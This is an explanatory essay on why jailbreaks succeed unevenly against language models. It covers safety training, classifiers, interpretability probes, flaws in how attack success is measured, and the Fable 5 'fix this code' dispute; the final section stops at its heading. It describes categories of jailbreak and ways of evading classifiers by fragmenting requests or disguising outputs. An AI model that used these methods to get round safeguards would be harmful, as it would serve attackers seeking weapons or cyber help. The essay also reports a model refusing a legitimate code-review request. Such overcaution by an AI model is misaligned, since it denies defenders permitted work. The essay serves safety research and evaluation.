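# Why jailbreaks succeed unevenly and why safety fine-tuning does not reliably suppress unwanted behaviour

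## How models are trained to refuse and what a jailbreak does

Chat assistants built on large language models will discuss nearly anything, but developers train them to refuse a small class of requests, such as those for help with weapons or malicious software. A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that makes a model comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that writes AI benchmarks, points out that an attack in a single message requires only the public prompt interface, not access to the model's weights or training data.

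In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe a mild case from OpenAI, where they work. They sent o3, one of the company's reasoning models, two messages that asked for the same electrical details of setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance and differed only in framing. The model refused when the user asked outright how to do it, but answered in full, with figures, when the request was worded tersely, like an engineering exercise. The information has innocent uses, since the material is common in fireworks, and Yuan and colleagues treat the episode more as a weakness of refusal training than as an attack.

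Why does one reframing work where another fails, and why did training not prevent this when the model had evidently learned to refuse the same information? Success also varies between models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an announcement from a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, reports that the same search turned up hundreds of universal jailbreaks (single methods that work across many requests) on two leading models and none on two others.

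### From predicting text to refusing

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, developers adjust the model's weights to raise the probability it gives the actual next token throughout an enormous body of text. The penalty for each token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it, so the penalty is 1.39 for a probability of 0.25 and 0.69 for a probability of 0.5. Pretraining rewards accurate prediction of all this text, including what people have written about explosives and software exploits. The result is a base model, which may continue a dangerous question with an answer, more questions or something irrelevant.

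Safety fine-tuning teaches a pretrained model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. It usually happens in the same stages as the training that turns the model into an assistant.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with good replies. The penalty is the same $-\log p$, now summed over the tokens of the reply, so the model learns to imitate the reply token by token. A safety dataset needs more than refusals, because a model that saw only harmful requests and apologies could learn to decline anything that mentions a knife, which researchers call over-refusal. *WildGuard* (2024), a dataset made for moderation tools, therefore mixes direct requests with adversarial ones, harmful with harmless, and refusals with compliances across its 86,759 training items. For reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, the examples can include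 the reasoning too. Yuan and colleagues attach the relevant safety policy to a prompt, record how a model reasons about the policy and replies, and discard the unsafe replies. They then train on the prompt without the policy text, so the model has to learn to recall the policy without being shown it.

Reinforcement learning (RL) dispenses with the model reply to copy. The model writes its own replies, a scorer grades them, and each update makes high-scoring replies more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scorer is a reward model, a second network that developers first train on people's preferences between replies, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains. What RL rewards is thus whatever the scorer happens to favour. OpenAI's older refusal training scored a reply by whether the model had correctly refused. Yuan and colleagues replaced this with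 a product of two scores between 0 and 1, helpfulness $h$ and safety $s$:

$$r = h \cdot s.$$

Under this rule, a detailed but clearly dangerous reply, with $h = 0.9$ and $s = 0$, scores 0. A polite refusal that offers safe alternatives, with perhaps $h = 0.5$ and $s = 1$, scores 0.5.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does away with both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced it, trains on the preferences themselves with a simple cross-entropy loss. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$, the loss is

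$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy from before this stage, $\sigma$ the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ a constant. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the frozen copy does the job of RLHF's explicit penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. At the outset the two models agree, both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one, then with $\beta = 1$ the loss falls to 0.22. It falls by exactly as much if the preferred reply stays where it was and the rejected one drops to a quarter. DPO rewards a gap between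 two replies, and a refusal can win that comparison without becoming likely in absolute terms.

Safety is a small part of this training. In the recipe that *Olmo 3* (2025) gives for an open reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, safety datasets supply about 90,000 of 2.27 million SFT examples (4%) and about 12,000 of 200,000 DPO prompts (6%). The RL stage covers mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no separate heading for safety. For each DPO prompt, the preferred reply comes from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. On safety prompts, the pairs therefore reward resemblance to the larger model, however that model responded.

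Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the published checkpoints from this family on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, with another model judging the final answers. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests. The reasoning version did so for 8.9% after SFT and 7.6% at the end of training, and the ordinary instruction-following version for 3.0% after SFT and 3.9% at the end. DPO raised the rate in both versions, and RL then lowered it. The way the developers built the preference pairs may have contributed to the rise, but comparing released checkpoints cannot show whether it did.

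### Inability and inhibition

A base model can fail by rambling or by not knowing the answer, as well as by withholding it, so the base model's 39.0% does not mean that it withheld the other 61%. An inability is a lack of the knowledge or skill an answer requires, while an inhibition is a trained tendency not to do something the model can still do.

Inhibition and inability can look the same from outside. If a change of framing brings out a correct, detailed answer, the model already had the ability, because the framing doesn't supply the chemistry or circuit design in the answer. The refusal by o3 was an inhibition in this sense. A failed jailbreak doesn't show whether the model is inhibited or unable to answer. *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a test of persuasive attacks on open models in several Indian languages, found the models easier to jailbreak in English and Hindi, which they handle fluently.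 Lower success in some of the other languages often reflected poor command of the language rather than stronger safety training. Such a model might well become easier to jailbreak in those languages as its command of them improves.

### The model's refusal and the screen around it

Commercial products usually have safeguards beyond the model's own training. Anthropic lists safety training, classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring as separate layers of protection for Claude Fable 5. The classifiers are smaller AI systems that inspect the traffic and can block it. Users often see only that no answer came, so they can easily mistake a block by another layer for a refusal by the model.

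Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 went on general release with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, with fewer, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker's request that gets slightly past the boundary is still harmless.

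These screens have changed as attackers learned their weak points. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Attackers could get past both by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces, or by having the model disguise its reply so that it made sense only alongside the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt as the model produces it. To save computation, they first run a classifier that uses less compute, which passes suspicious exchanges on to one that uses more. In shadow deployment, where a system runs on real traffic without acting on it, the final version flagged 0.05% of exchanges.

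An attack on such a product may have to defeat both layers. The request must be clear enough for the model to answer, yet disguised enough that the classifier doesn't detect it. Cunningham and colleagues used GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, to measure how much disguise reduces Claude Opus 4's accuracy. The model scored 74.2% in plain text, 49% under one attack that fragments the request and obscures the output, and 32.3% under another. A disguise that gets past a model's refusal can therefore also make the model less able to answer. Cunningham and colleagues find the gap between the two attacks worrying because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

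Anthropic uses "jailbreak" to mean bypassing any of these safeguards, including classifiers. Research on model internals mostly concerns the narrower case in which a model answers despite being trained to refuse. A product's robustness to jailbreaks doesn't prove that the underlying model is robust.

### Kinds of jailbreak

Kumari, in *Explained*, a newspaper overview, and the research literature describe much the same repertoire:

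- Role-play asks the model to answer as a fictional character, or as an expert whom the usual restrictions supposedly do not bind.
- Persuasion and rephrasing leave the request readable but give it a more innocent wording or a reason to comply, such as the appeals to authority, emotion or urgency that *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) catalogues.
- Encodings and rare languages put the request into a cipher, an odd spelling or a little-used language that the model can still decode.
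- Optimised strings are sequences of characters, often meaningless to a reader, that a search algorithm has adjusted until the model complies.
- Multi-turn approaches start from ordinary questions and move towards the harmful one over several messages.
- Long-context attacks fill the prompt with invented examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests.

MLCommons wants a benchmark to assign every attack to exactly one category, according to how it manipulates the model. This makes results comparable, but attackers can mix techniques from different categories. FAR.AI built its test by combining more than 60 publicly documented techniques.

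### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and following a prompt through one shows where an attack could act. For example, with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model used in many of the experiments, software wraps the user's request in a chat template before the model processes it. The template is a fixed format that marks who is speaking. The wrapped prompt starts with system tokens, followed by the instruction tokens that the user wrote, and then a few post-instruction tokens that close the user's turn and open the assistant's.

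The model turns each token into a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers, and passes the vectors through 32 layers. In each layer, attention heads fetch information from earlier tokens, with each head weighting those tokens differently. A feed-forward block then processes each token's vector separately. The attention heads and the feed-forward block each add their output to the vector, and the running total passes to the next layer. Researchers call this total the residual stream, and the numbers in it at any point are the model's activations.

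Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vectors at the system tokens are the same whatever the user asks afterwards. Kumar and Ahuja (2026) can therefore ignore these vectors in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*. The text of the post-instruction tokens is also the same from one chat to the next, but their vectors differ because attention heads have moved information about the request into them. The model computes the first token of its reply at the last post-instruction token.

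The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores to probabilities. Suppose only two opening tokens were possible, one leading to an apology with a logit of 4 and one leading to an answer with a logit of 2. Their probabilities would be 0.88 and 0.12, so sampling would start an answer about one time in eight without any change to the prompt. A jailbreak has to change these probabilities, or those at some later token, using only the input text.

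### Reading and changing activations

To find out what a jailbreak changes inside the model, researchers compare activations across prompts. They look for a direction, a line in the space of activations along which some property varies. For example, suppose the residual stream has two numbers instead of 4,096, and that at the last post-instruction token harmful requests average $(4, 3)$ and harmless ones $(1, -1)$. The difference is $(3, 4)$, and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction $d = (0.6, 0.8)$. Multiplying an activation's entries by the matching entries of $d$ and adding the results gives its position along $d$. This is $4.8$ for the harmful average and $-0.2$ for the harmless average. If a plainly worded harmful request sits at $(4, 3)$ and a jailbreak version of it at $(2, 1)$, their positions along $d$ are $4.8$ and $2.0$.

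A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. In its simplest form, which Cunningham and colleagues take as their starting point, it computes

$$p = \sigma(w^{\top} h + b)$$

for an activation $h$, with a learned vector $w$ and a learned constant $b$. Set $w = d$ and $b = -2.3$, which puts the boundary halfway between the two averages. The plain request then gets a probability of harm of 0.92 and the jailbreak 0.43, so at a threshold of one half the probe misses the jailbreak.

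An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it when deciding whether to refuse. The probe may even be detecting something else, for instance if every harmful request in its training data was short and began with a verb. These limits matter a great deal for explaining refusal but hardly matter for a safeguard, which needs only a reliable correlation to raise an alarm. Cunningham and colleagues use probes as safeguards because the model has already computed the activations, so a probe adds negligible computation.

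Testing whether a direction causes a behaviour requires an intervention such as steering, which adds a multiple of the direction to the activations, or removes the direction, while the model runs. Adding $3d$ to the jailbreak's $(2, 1)$ gives $(3.8, 3.4)$ and raises its component along $d$ from $2.0$ to $5.0$. Removing $d$ gives $(0.8, -0.6)$, whose component along $d$ is zero. If the model now refuses what it would have answered, or the reverse, the direction affects behaviour, and researchers have identified refusal directions by this kind of test. The size of the change is hard to choose. Kumar and Ahuja warn that too small a change may do nothing, while too large a one can push the activations outside the model's normal range and result in nonsense.

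Activation patching copies values from another run, so there is no need to guess how large a change to make. Here it would replace the jailbreak's $(2, 1)$ with the plain request's $(4, 3)$ to test whether the refusal returns. A narrower patch changes only the component along $d$, from $2.0$ to $4.8$, which gives $(3.68, 3.24)$ and leaves the rest of the jailbreak's activation unchanged. If the narrow patch restores refusal, the difference along $d$ at that token was enough to account for the lost refusal. However, patching requires matching tokens between the two runs, which is difficult when the jailbreak is many times longer than the request it disguises.

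Both methods need a direction to work on, and a researcher who starts from harmful and harmless prompts will only find directions that separate those. A sparse autoencoder searches without such labels. It is a small network that takes an activation $x$, expresses it through a long list of features $f$, and rebuilds it:

$$f = \phi(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d.$$

Here $\phi$ is a non-linear function, and the matrices $W$ and constants $b$ are learned. Training penalises reconstruction errors and pushes most features to zero on any one input, so that each activation is a sum of a few active parts. In the toy case, suppose one feature points along $(0.6, 0.8)$ and responds to danger, a second points along $(1, 0)$ and responds to electrical topics, and a third is inactive. The plain request then breaks down into 3.75 units of danger and 1.75 of electricity, and the jailbreak breaks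 down into 1.25 units of each. The jailbreak measured $2.0$ along $d$ earlier because the electrical feature also points partly that way. The breakdown shows that the jailbreak cuts the danger feature to a third but keeps most of the electrical feature, which a single probe score could not show.

A transcoder has the same form as an autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce a feed-forward block's output from the block's input, again through a few active features. This lets researchers trace how features in one layer raise or lower features in later ones, whereas an autoencoder only shows which features are active at a single place.

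Neither tool is exact. The reconstruction always loses something, and a name like "danger" is a person's interpretation of the inputs that activate a feature. Testing whether the feature matters to refusal requires another intervention, in this case raising its activation from 1.25 back to 3.75 on the jailbreak prompt and running the model again.

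## How much jailbreak success varies, and how much of the variation is measurement

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has spent two years attacking the safeguards of most leading AI developers. Its testers look for universal jailbreaks that keep producing accurate, harmful information over the many exchanges a real project would take, which is harder than getting a single offensive reply. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* how long his team took to find them on different targets.

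One team eventually jailbroke every model it tried, but the time needed varied by model and by type of harm. One model took about 10 minutes, while another released six months later took over seven hours (roughly 40 times as long). On a single model, the team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm (a roughly 30-fold difference). The latest models from different providers took between about 30 minutes and about five hours (a roughly 10-fold difference).

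Jailbreak success also depends on the attacker's access to the model. When a developer publishes a model's weights, attackers can change the model itself instead of finding a prompt that gets past its safeguards. According to the summary accompanying Davies's talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. The Indian Express describes a public tool that removes the safeguards from such models with very little effort, and one security executive says people can now do this from a phone.

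Davies calls attack time a rough metric. It can exaggerate the improvement because his team broke the earlier model with a public attack they already knew, so the 10 minutes exclude the time its inventors spent developing it. It can also understate the improvement because the team's methods grew more sophisticated over the two years, so an hour of attack on the later model probably involved more skill than an hour on the earlier one.

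The gap between domains explains how a developer can truthfully report strong resistance to jailbreaks in biology in a system card (the document it publishes on a new model's abilities and risks) while users are already posting toxic output from the same model.

### Capability or investment

More capable models were slightly harder to jailbreak in a competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, in which people attacked models in many different situations. Davies plotted each model's robustness against its score on the GPQA science questions, an admittedly flawed stand-in for capability. A straight line through the points accounts for just under 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.31). Some people had expected models to become hard to jailbreak simply by becoming smarter, because a smarter model would understand what an attacker was trying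 to do.

Davies's explanation is that companies have put separate classifiers and extra training into a few kinds of misuse, and attack times have risen for those kinds. The weak correlation alone doesn't establish this, because anything other than capability could account for the remaining 90%. The comparison within one model is better evidence, because the model's general intelligence was the same for every kind of request and so can't explain why biology took 30 times as long. A stricter standard of success in biology, where an answer has to be accurate to be useful, might explain some of the gap, but it would have to be much stricter to explain all of it.

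OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) fits this explanation. OpenAI tested its models against multi-turn jailbreaks without the surrounding safeguards. The new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, resisted them about as well as GPT-5.5, although it is more capable. OpenAI treats these scores as only directional, since it is still revising the test. Over the same period, OpenAI greatly tightened the whole system, and it estimates that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models.

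A newer and more capable model isn't automatically stricter. Sol itself gave safe replies to 94.3% of the most severe biology prompts, down from 95.8% for GPT-5.5, but it handled 98.9% of harmless biology requests without over-refusing, up from 91.7%. OpenAI may have given up a little safety for a large gain in usefulness.

If much of the recent progress sits in the classifiers, then a long attack time reveals rather little about refusal training.

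### One model, opposite results

*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* reports 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each model, across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives and cybersecurity.

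FAR.AI also reported the cost of finding one universal jailbreak, which was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI's page *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a cost of $24 for Grok on cybersecurity alone. For the two models where it found no universal jailbreak, FAR.AI can say only that the cost is above $14,200, so the hundredfold gap it reports is a lower bound.

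AISI attacked GPT-5.6 Sol too, and found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing. OpenAI acknowledges that the testers often developed them within hours, and that some let the model work through long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. In May 2026, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that AISI had also found a jailbreak for the previous model that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied.

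FAR.AI found no jailbreaks on Sol, while AISI found them every time it looked. These results can both be right because the two organisations used different techniques and had different access. FAR.AI combined publicly documented techniques, which any developer can test against in advance. AISI's experts could read the reasoning of the monitor that screens conversations and the exact wording of the policy it enforces, and could immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. A real attacker would have none of this information. OpenAI also worked to fix each jailbreak that AISI reported, so FAR.AI may have tested a stronger version of the system. AISI still expects further testing to find similar attacks.

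In FAR.AI's counts, the number of universal jailbreaks found depended heavily on the attacker. Random assembly produced 63 of those on Grok and 18 of those on Gemini. Expert-guided attacks produced the other 385 and 231, although there were only half as many of them. A model's robustness score therefore always applies to a particular attacker, with a certain amount of time and knowledge.

More recent testing also suggests that persistence and access matter. Gray Swan (2026), which also evaluates models privately for AI labs, launched a self-funded public tracker of AI hazards in December. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate and that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure. The tracker's most striking figures, however, are for prompt injection,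 in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else. Within 15 attacks, testers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and an open Nvidia model 94.3% of the time. These aren't jailbreak rates, because the user hasn't asked for anything harmful.

### Poetry and persuasion

Some attacks change only the style of the request. The Indian Express reports that researchers in Italy got 31 AI systems to ignore their safety controls by putting dangerous questions into verse and metaphor. Piercosma Bisconti, one of the researchers, thinks nearly any change of style could do the same. Counting systems shows how widely an attack works but not how often it works on each one, because a model that complies with one poem in a hundred counts the same as one that complies with every poem.

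The psychologist Robert Cialdini, with Lennart Meincke, Angela Duckworth and colleagues, tested whether tactics that persuade people also work on language models. Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards* describes their study, which covered models from three leading labs, including OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Meincke concludes that basic persuasion techniques are enough to get past the models' protections. Persuasion doesn't disguise the request, so it is hard to attribute the result to the models misunderstanding what the user wanted.

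In a separate experiment, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania spent less than $50 attacking six models with prompts that focused on misinformation. They succeeded every time with models from Meta and DeepSeek and more than 80% of the time with those from Google and OpenAI. This spread is much narrower than the one FAR.AI found, in a domain where developers have probably invested less in safeguards than they have for weapons or cyberattacks.

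MLCommons compared the safety ratings of 39 models in normal use with their scores under jailbreak attack, and all of them did worse under attack.

### When success rates can be compared

Most research papers report an attack success rate rather than hours or dollars, and they often compare their rates with those in other papers. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many of these comparisons are meaningless. They use the analogy of a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new drug survive for two years and 40% on the old drug survive for three. The higher percentage doesn't show that the new drug is better.

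In their account, a success rate is an estimate of an underlying probability, and researchers have to state which one by specifying the kinds of harmful request, what counts as success, and the conditions of the attack, such as how many tries the attacker gets. Two rates are comparable only if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and the experiments measured them accurately. Bigger samples and tighter error bars don't ensure either condition.

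The term itself is misleading. "Attack success rate" sounds like the share of attacks that worked, but researchers usually report the share of requests for which at least one attack worked. How far apart those two quantities can be depends on the number of tries. If a request has a chance $p$ of succeeding on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that it succeeds at least once in $K$ tries is

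$$1 - (1 - p)^K.$$

Suppose model A has a 1% chance per try of complying with any harmful request. For half of the requests, model B has a 2% chance per try, and it never complies with the rest. Both have an average jailbreak success rate of 1% on a single try, so a one-shot benchmark could not distinguish them. After 100 tries per request, A would have complied at least once with about 63% of requests ($1 - 0.99^{100}$), and B with about 43% (half of $1 - 0.98^{100}$).

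The order can even reverse. For a fifth of requests, Model C has a 10% chance of complying on each try, and it never complies with the rest.

| Tries per request | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% | 13.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 43.4% | 20.0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50.0% | 20.0% |

On a single try, C yields twice as often as A, but after 100 tries A has yielded on three times as many requests as C. The single-try figure is better for estimating how often ordinary users will get a harmful answer, and the 100-try figure is closer to what a determined attacker could obtain. The three models would also need different explanations. A has a small chance of answering any request, whereas B and C sometimes answer certain requests and never answer the rest, a difference that averaging over requests hides.

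### Repeated tries in published results

Chouldechova and colleagues found the same effect in a well-known comparison from 2023. Varying the settings used to sample a model's replies had a reported success rate of 89% on requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, against 31% for an attack with an optimised string. But the sampling method produced 392 replies to choose from for each request, while the optimised string produced one. Even a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

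To measure the effect of the settings themselves, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models with the same 100 requests. They drew 49 replies per request under each of 49 settings. One of the things they varied was temperature, which controls how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. The success rate for a single reply was about 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies still rose with temperature.

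This is because higher temperature lowered the chance of success for many requests that had been fairly easy and raised it from practically zero to slightly above zero for others. So the average barely changed, but repeated sampling could now succeed on many more requests. In terms of the earlier example, raising the temperature moved the model away from C and towards A.

Repeating an undisguised request is a strong attack by itself. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 such requests from another study and put each to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a high temperature. The model complied at least once with 83% of them. In the original study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% with roughly as many tries, and many others stayed below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so their results are only roughly comparable, but if a method succeeds no more often than 50 repetitions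 of the plain request, its results are not evidence that the disguise helps.

Treating tries as independent is a simplification. Attackers learn from each refusal, which makes their later tries better than their earlier ones. But companies also monitor for repeated attempts. OpenAI can restrict or ban accounts that keep probing, so an attacker who would succeed on the hundredth try may never reach it.

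An attacker is less likely to succeed on a long task if each turn needs its own jailbreak, because every one of them has to work. OpenAI assumes that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns. An attack with a 90% chance of success per turn would get through 50 turns only about 0.5% of the time. This is why OpenAI and AISI concentrate on universal jailbreaks, which an attacker can reuse at each step.

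### Harmless requests, mistaken judges and useless answers

The choice of requests can distort a success rate. The 160 requests were supposed to violate the usage policies of large AI companies, but Chouldechova and colleagues found several that plainly didn't, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. In the category of political activities, they judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of ten requests. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. The original study had reported its highest success rate on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, over 80%, in this category. Counting answers to acceptable requests as successful jailbreaks inflates these rates, including the 83% from repeated asking.

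The judge is the next source of error. It is usually another language model or a classifier, because people can't read tens of thousands of replies. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the judge will on average report

$$\text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha),$$

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes it recognises, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failures it mistakes for successes.

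Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems against which exactly half of all attacks succeed, and a judge that is right about 80% of the replies from each. The judge would still report a success rate of 46% for one system and 60% for the other if it caught 76% of successes and counted 16% of failures as successes on the first, but caught 90% and miscounted 30% on the second. Because its overall accuracy is the same on both systems, publishing only that figure would not reveal the discrepancy.

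There is some evidence that judges score some models less accurately than others. In tests of one attack, both a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for harm, which rarely happened with other models. Studies have also found that language-model judges tend to favour their own output. Few jailbreak studies check their judge separately for each model under attack.

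False alarms distort the measured success rate most when jailbreaks rarely succeed. If the true rate is 3% and a judge catches every unsafe reply but wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones, the measured rate will be 4.0%. Latif and colleagues measured a rise of about that size, from 3.0% to 3.9%, between two checkpoints of the Olmo instruction model. A change in the style of the safe replies could have produced that rise by causing more false alarms.

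Some replies sound helpful but are useless because the model agrees to the request and then makes up the contents. Mei and colleagues (cited by Chouldechova and colleagues) showed that common judges count these hallucinated replies as successes. This could inflate the measured success of attacks that rely on meaningless strings, since a confused model may be more likely to produce nonsense that looks like an answer. In the 2023 comparison, the judge even counted replies containing only a special token as successes, and the researchers had to filter them out.

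One remedy is to score what the attacker can do with the answer. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, then ran the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the attack barely reduced the model's ability. By contrast, the disguises that Cunningham and colleagues tested on Claude Opus 4 cut its accuracy on science questions by a third or more. A judge that checked only for compliance would miss that difference. With OpenAI's safeguards switched on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0% of the CyberGym tasks at first and none after the company patched the system.

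These measurement problems can easily create a gap of 10 or 20 percentage points, which is as large as the gap between developers in the Cisco experiment and larger than many differences between published attack methods. They can't plausibly explain FAR.AI's result. To make a robust model appear to have 448 universal jailbreaks, a judge would have to wrongly mark more than three quarters of the replies in a domain as successful, hundreds of times over, while making no such mistake on two other models. The 30-fold difference in attack time between biology and other harms on one model is also too large for scoring alone to explain. Jailbreak success really is uneven, but a ranking of models or attacks that differ by a few points may well reflect measurement error.

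### The dispute over "fix this code"

Even with a perfect judge, measured jailbreak success depends on what counts as a jailbreak, and in June 2026 the US government and Anthropic did not share a definition. On 12 June the government barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to switch both off for everyone. *15 posts tagged "jailbreaking"*, a collection of notes by the software developer Willison, reproduces Anthropic's statement. The company understood that the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, and called it a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" that essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

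Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the government's report at Anthropic's request and says she wasn't paid for it, has described the test. Researchers took open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it did. They then turned the output into scripts that tested the repairs, which took several manual steps. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* attributes the discovery to Amazon.

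Judged by behaviour alone, this looks like a typical jailbreak. The model refused a request, the testers reworded it, and the model then did much the same work. A benchmark that listed "review the code" as a harmful request would have recorded a success. Moussouris objects that the second request was legitimate, that defenders make such requests every day, and that removing the ability would make the model worse at fixing bugs. Techzine adds that weaker models, including the open-source Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and considers the jailbreak minor at most.

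Whether anything was bypassed depends on what Fable 5 was supposed to refuse. Anthropic later published its intended boundaries. It classes fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities as benign, and finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find as low-risk, though its classifiers block many such requests as a precaution. By those boundaries, the model was right to comply later, and the surprising event was its earlier refusal. But Anthropic drew up this public list after the dispute began and had an obvious interest in where the lines fell. The case also doesn't fit the categories neatly, because a script that tests a repair may have to trigger the flaw. That brings it close to an exploit, and Anthropic does intend to block the automatic generation of exploits.

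The same ambiguity affects loopholes that developers know about and leave open. The Indian Express reports that researchers at the security firm LayerX got Claude to attack a network by telling it that they were testing the network's defences. The loophole was still open weeks after they told Anthropic about it. Closing it might stop criminals, but it might also stop companies from testing their own systems. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, co-written by FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, complains more generally that labs listen to reports of jailbreaks but contest their severity and decide for themselves when to act.

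### Grading severity

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, published a framework for rating jailbreaks that covers only cybersecurity. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* says raters give each jailbreak four scores from zero to three. Two scores measure severity, meaning how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do and how wide a range of tasks it covers. The other two measure likelihood, meaning how easily someone could discover the technique and put it to use. The scores combine into a rating from low to critical.

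Capability gain counts most and limits how much the other scores can change the result. A jailbreak scores zero on this measure if the attacker gains nothing over existing models and tools, and three if the jailbroken model performs about as well as one with no safeguards. For example, getting a model to flood a website with traffic adds little, because criminals can already buy that service. The score would rise if the model made a better attack possible than anything on sale. For scope, a jailbreak that works on a single target scores zero, and one that works without redesign across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack scores three.

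The design closely follows a draft that Anthropic published after the Fable 5 dispute. In that draft, scoring stops if the capability gain is zero, and the finding is classed as informational. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell before anyone else would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw, even though the model would have behaved identically. If Anthropic is right that other public models could find the vulnerabilities in the government's test, "fix this code" would also score zero.

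Such a scale helps a company decide what to repair first, but it makes a jailbreak's severity depend on what other companies' models allow. A jailbreak that removes all of a model's refusals can be rated trivial if a competitor's model gives the same help freely. It would still be as informative about why refusal fails as a jailbreak rated critical. The Forum advises against relying on the framework yet and, as Kumari notes, is taking comments on this first version until 21 December 2026.

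## Why refusal training leaves gaps: conflicting aims and unfamiliar inputs

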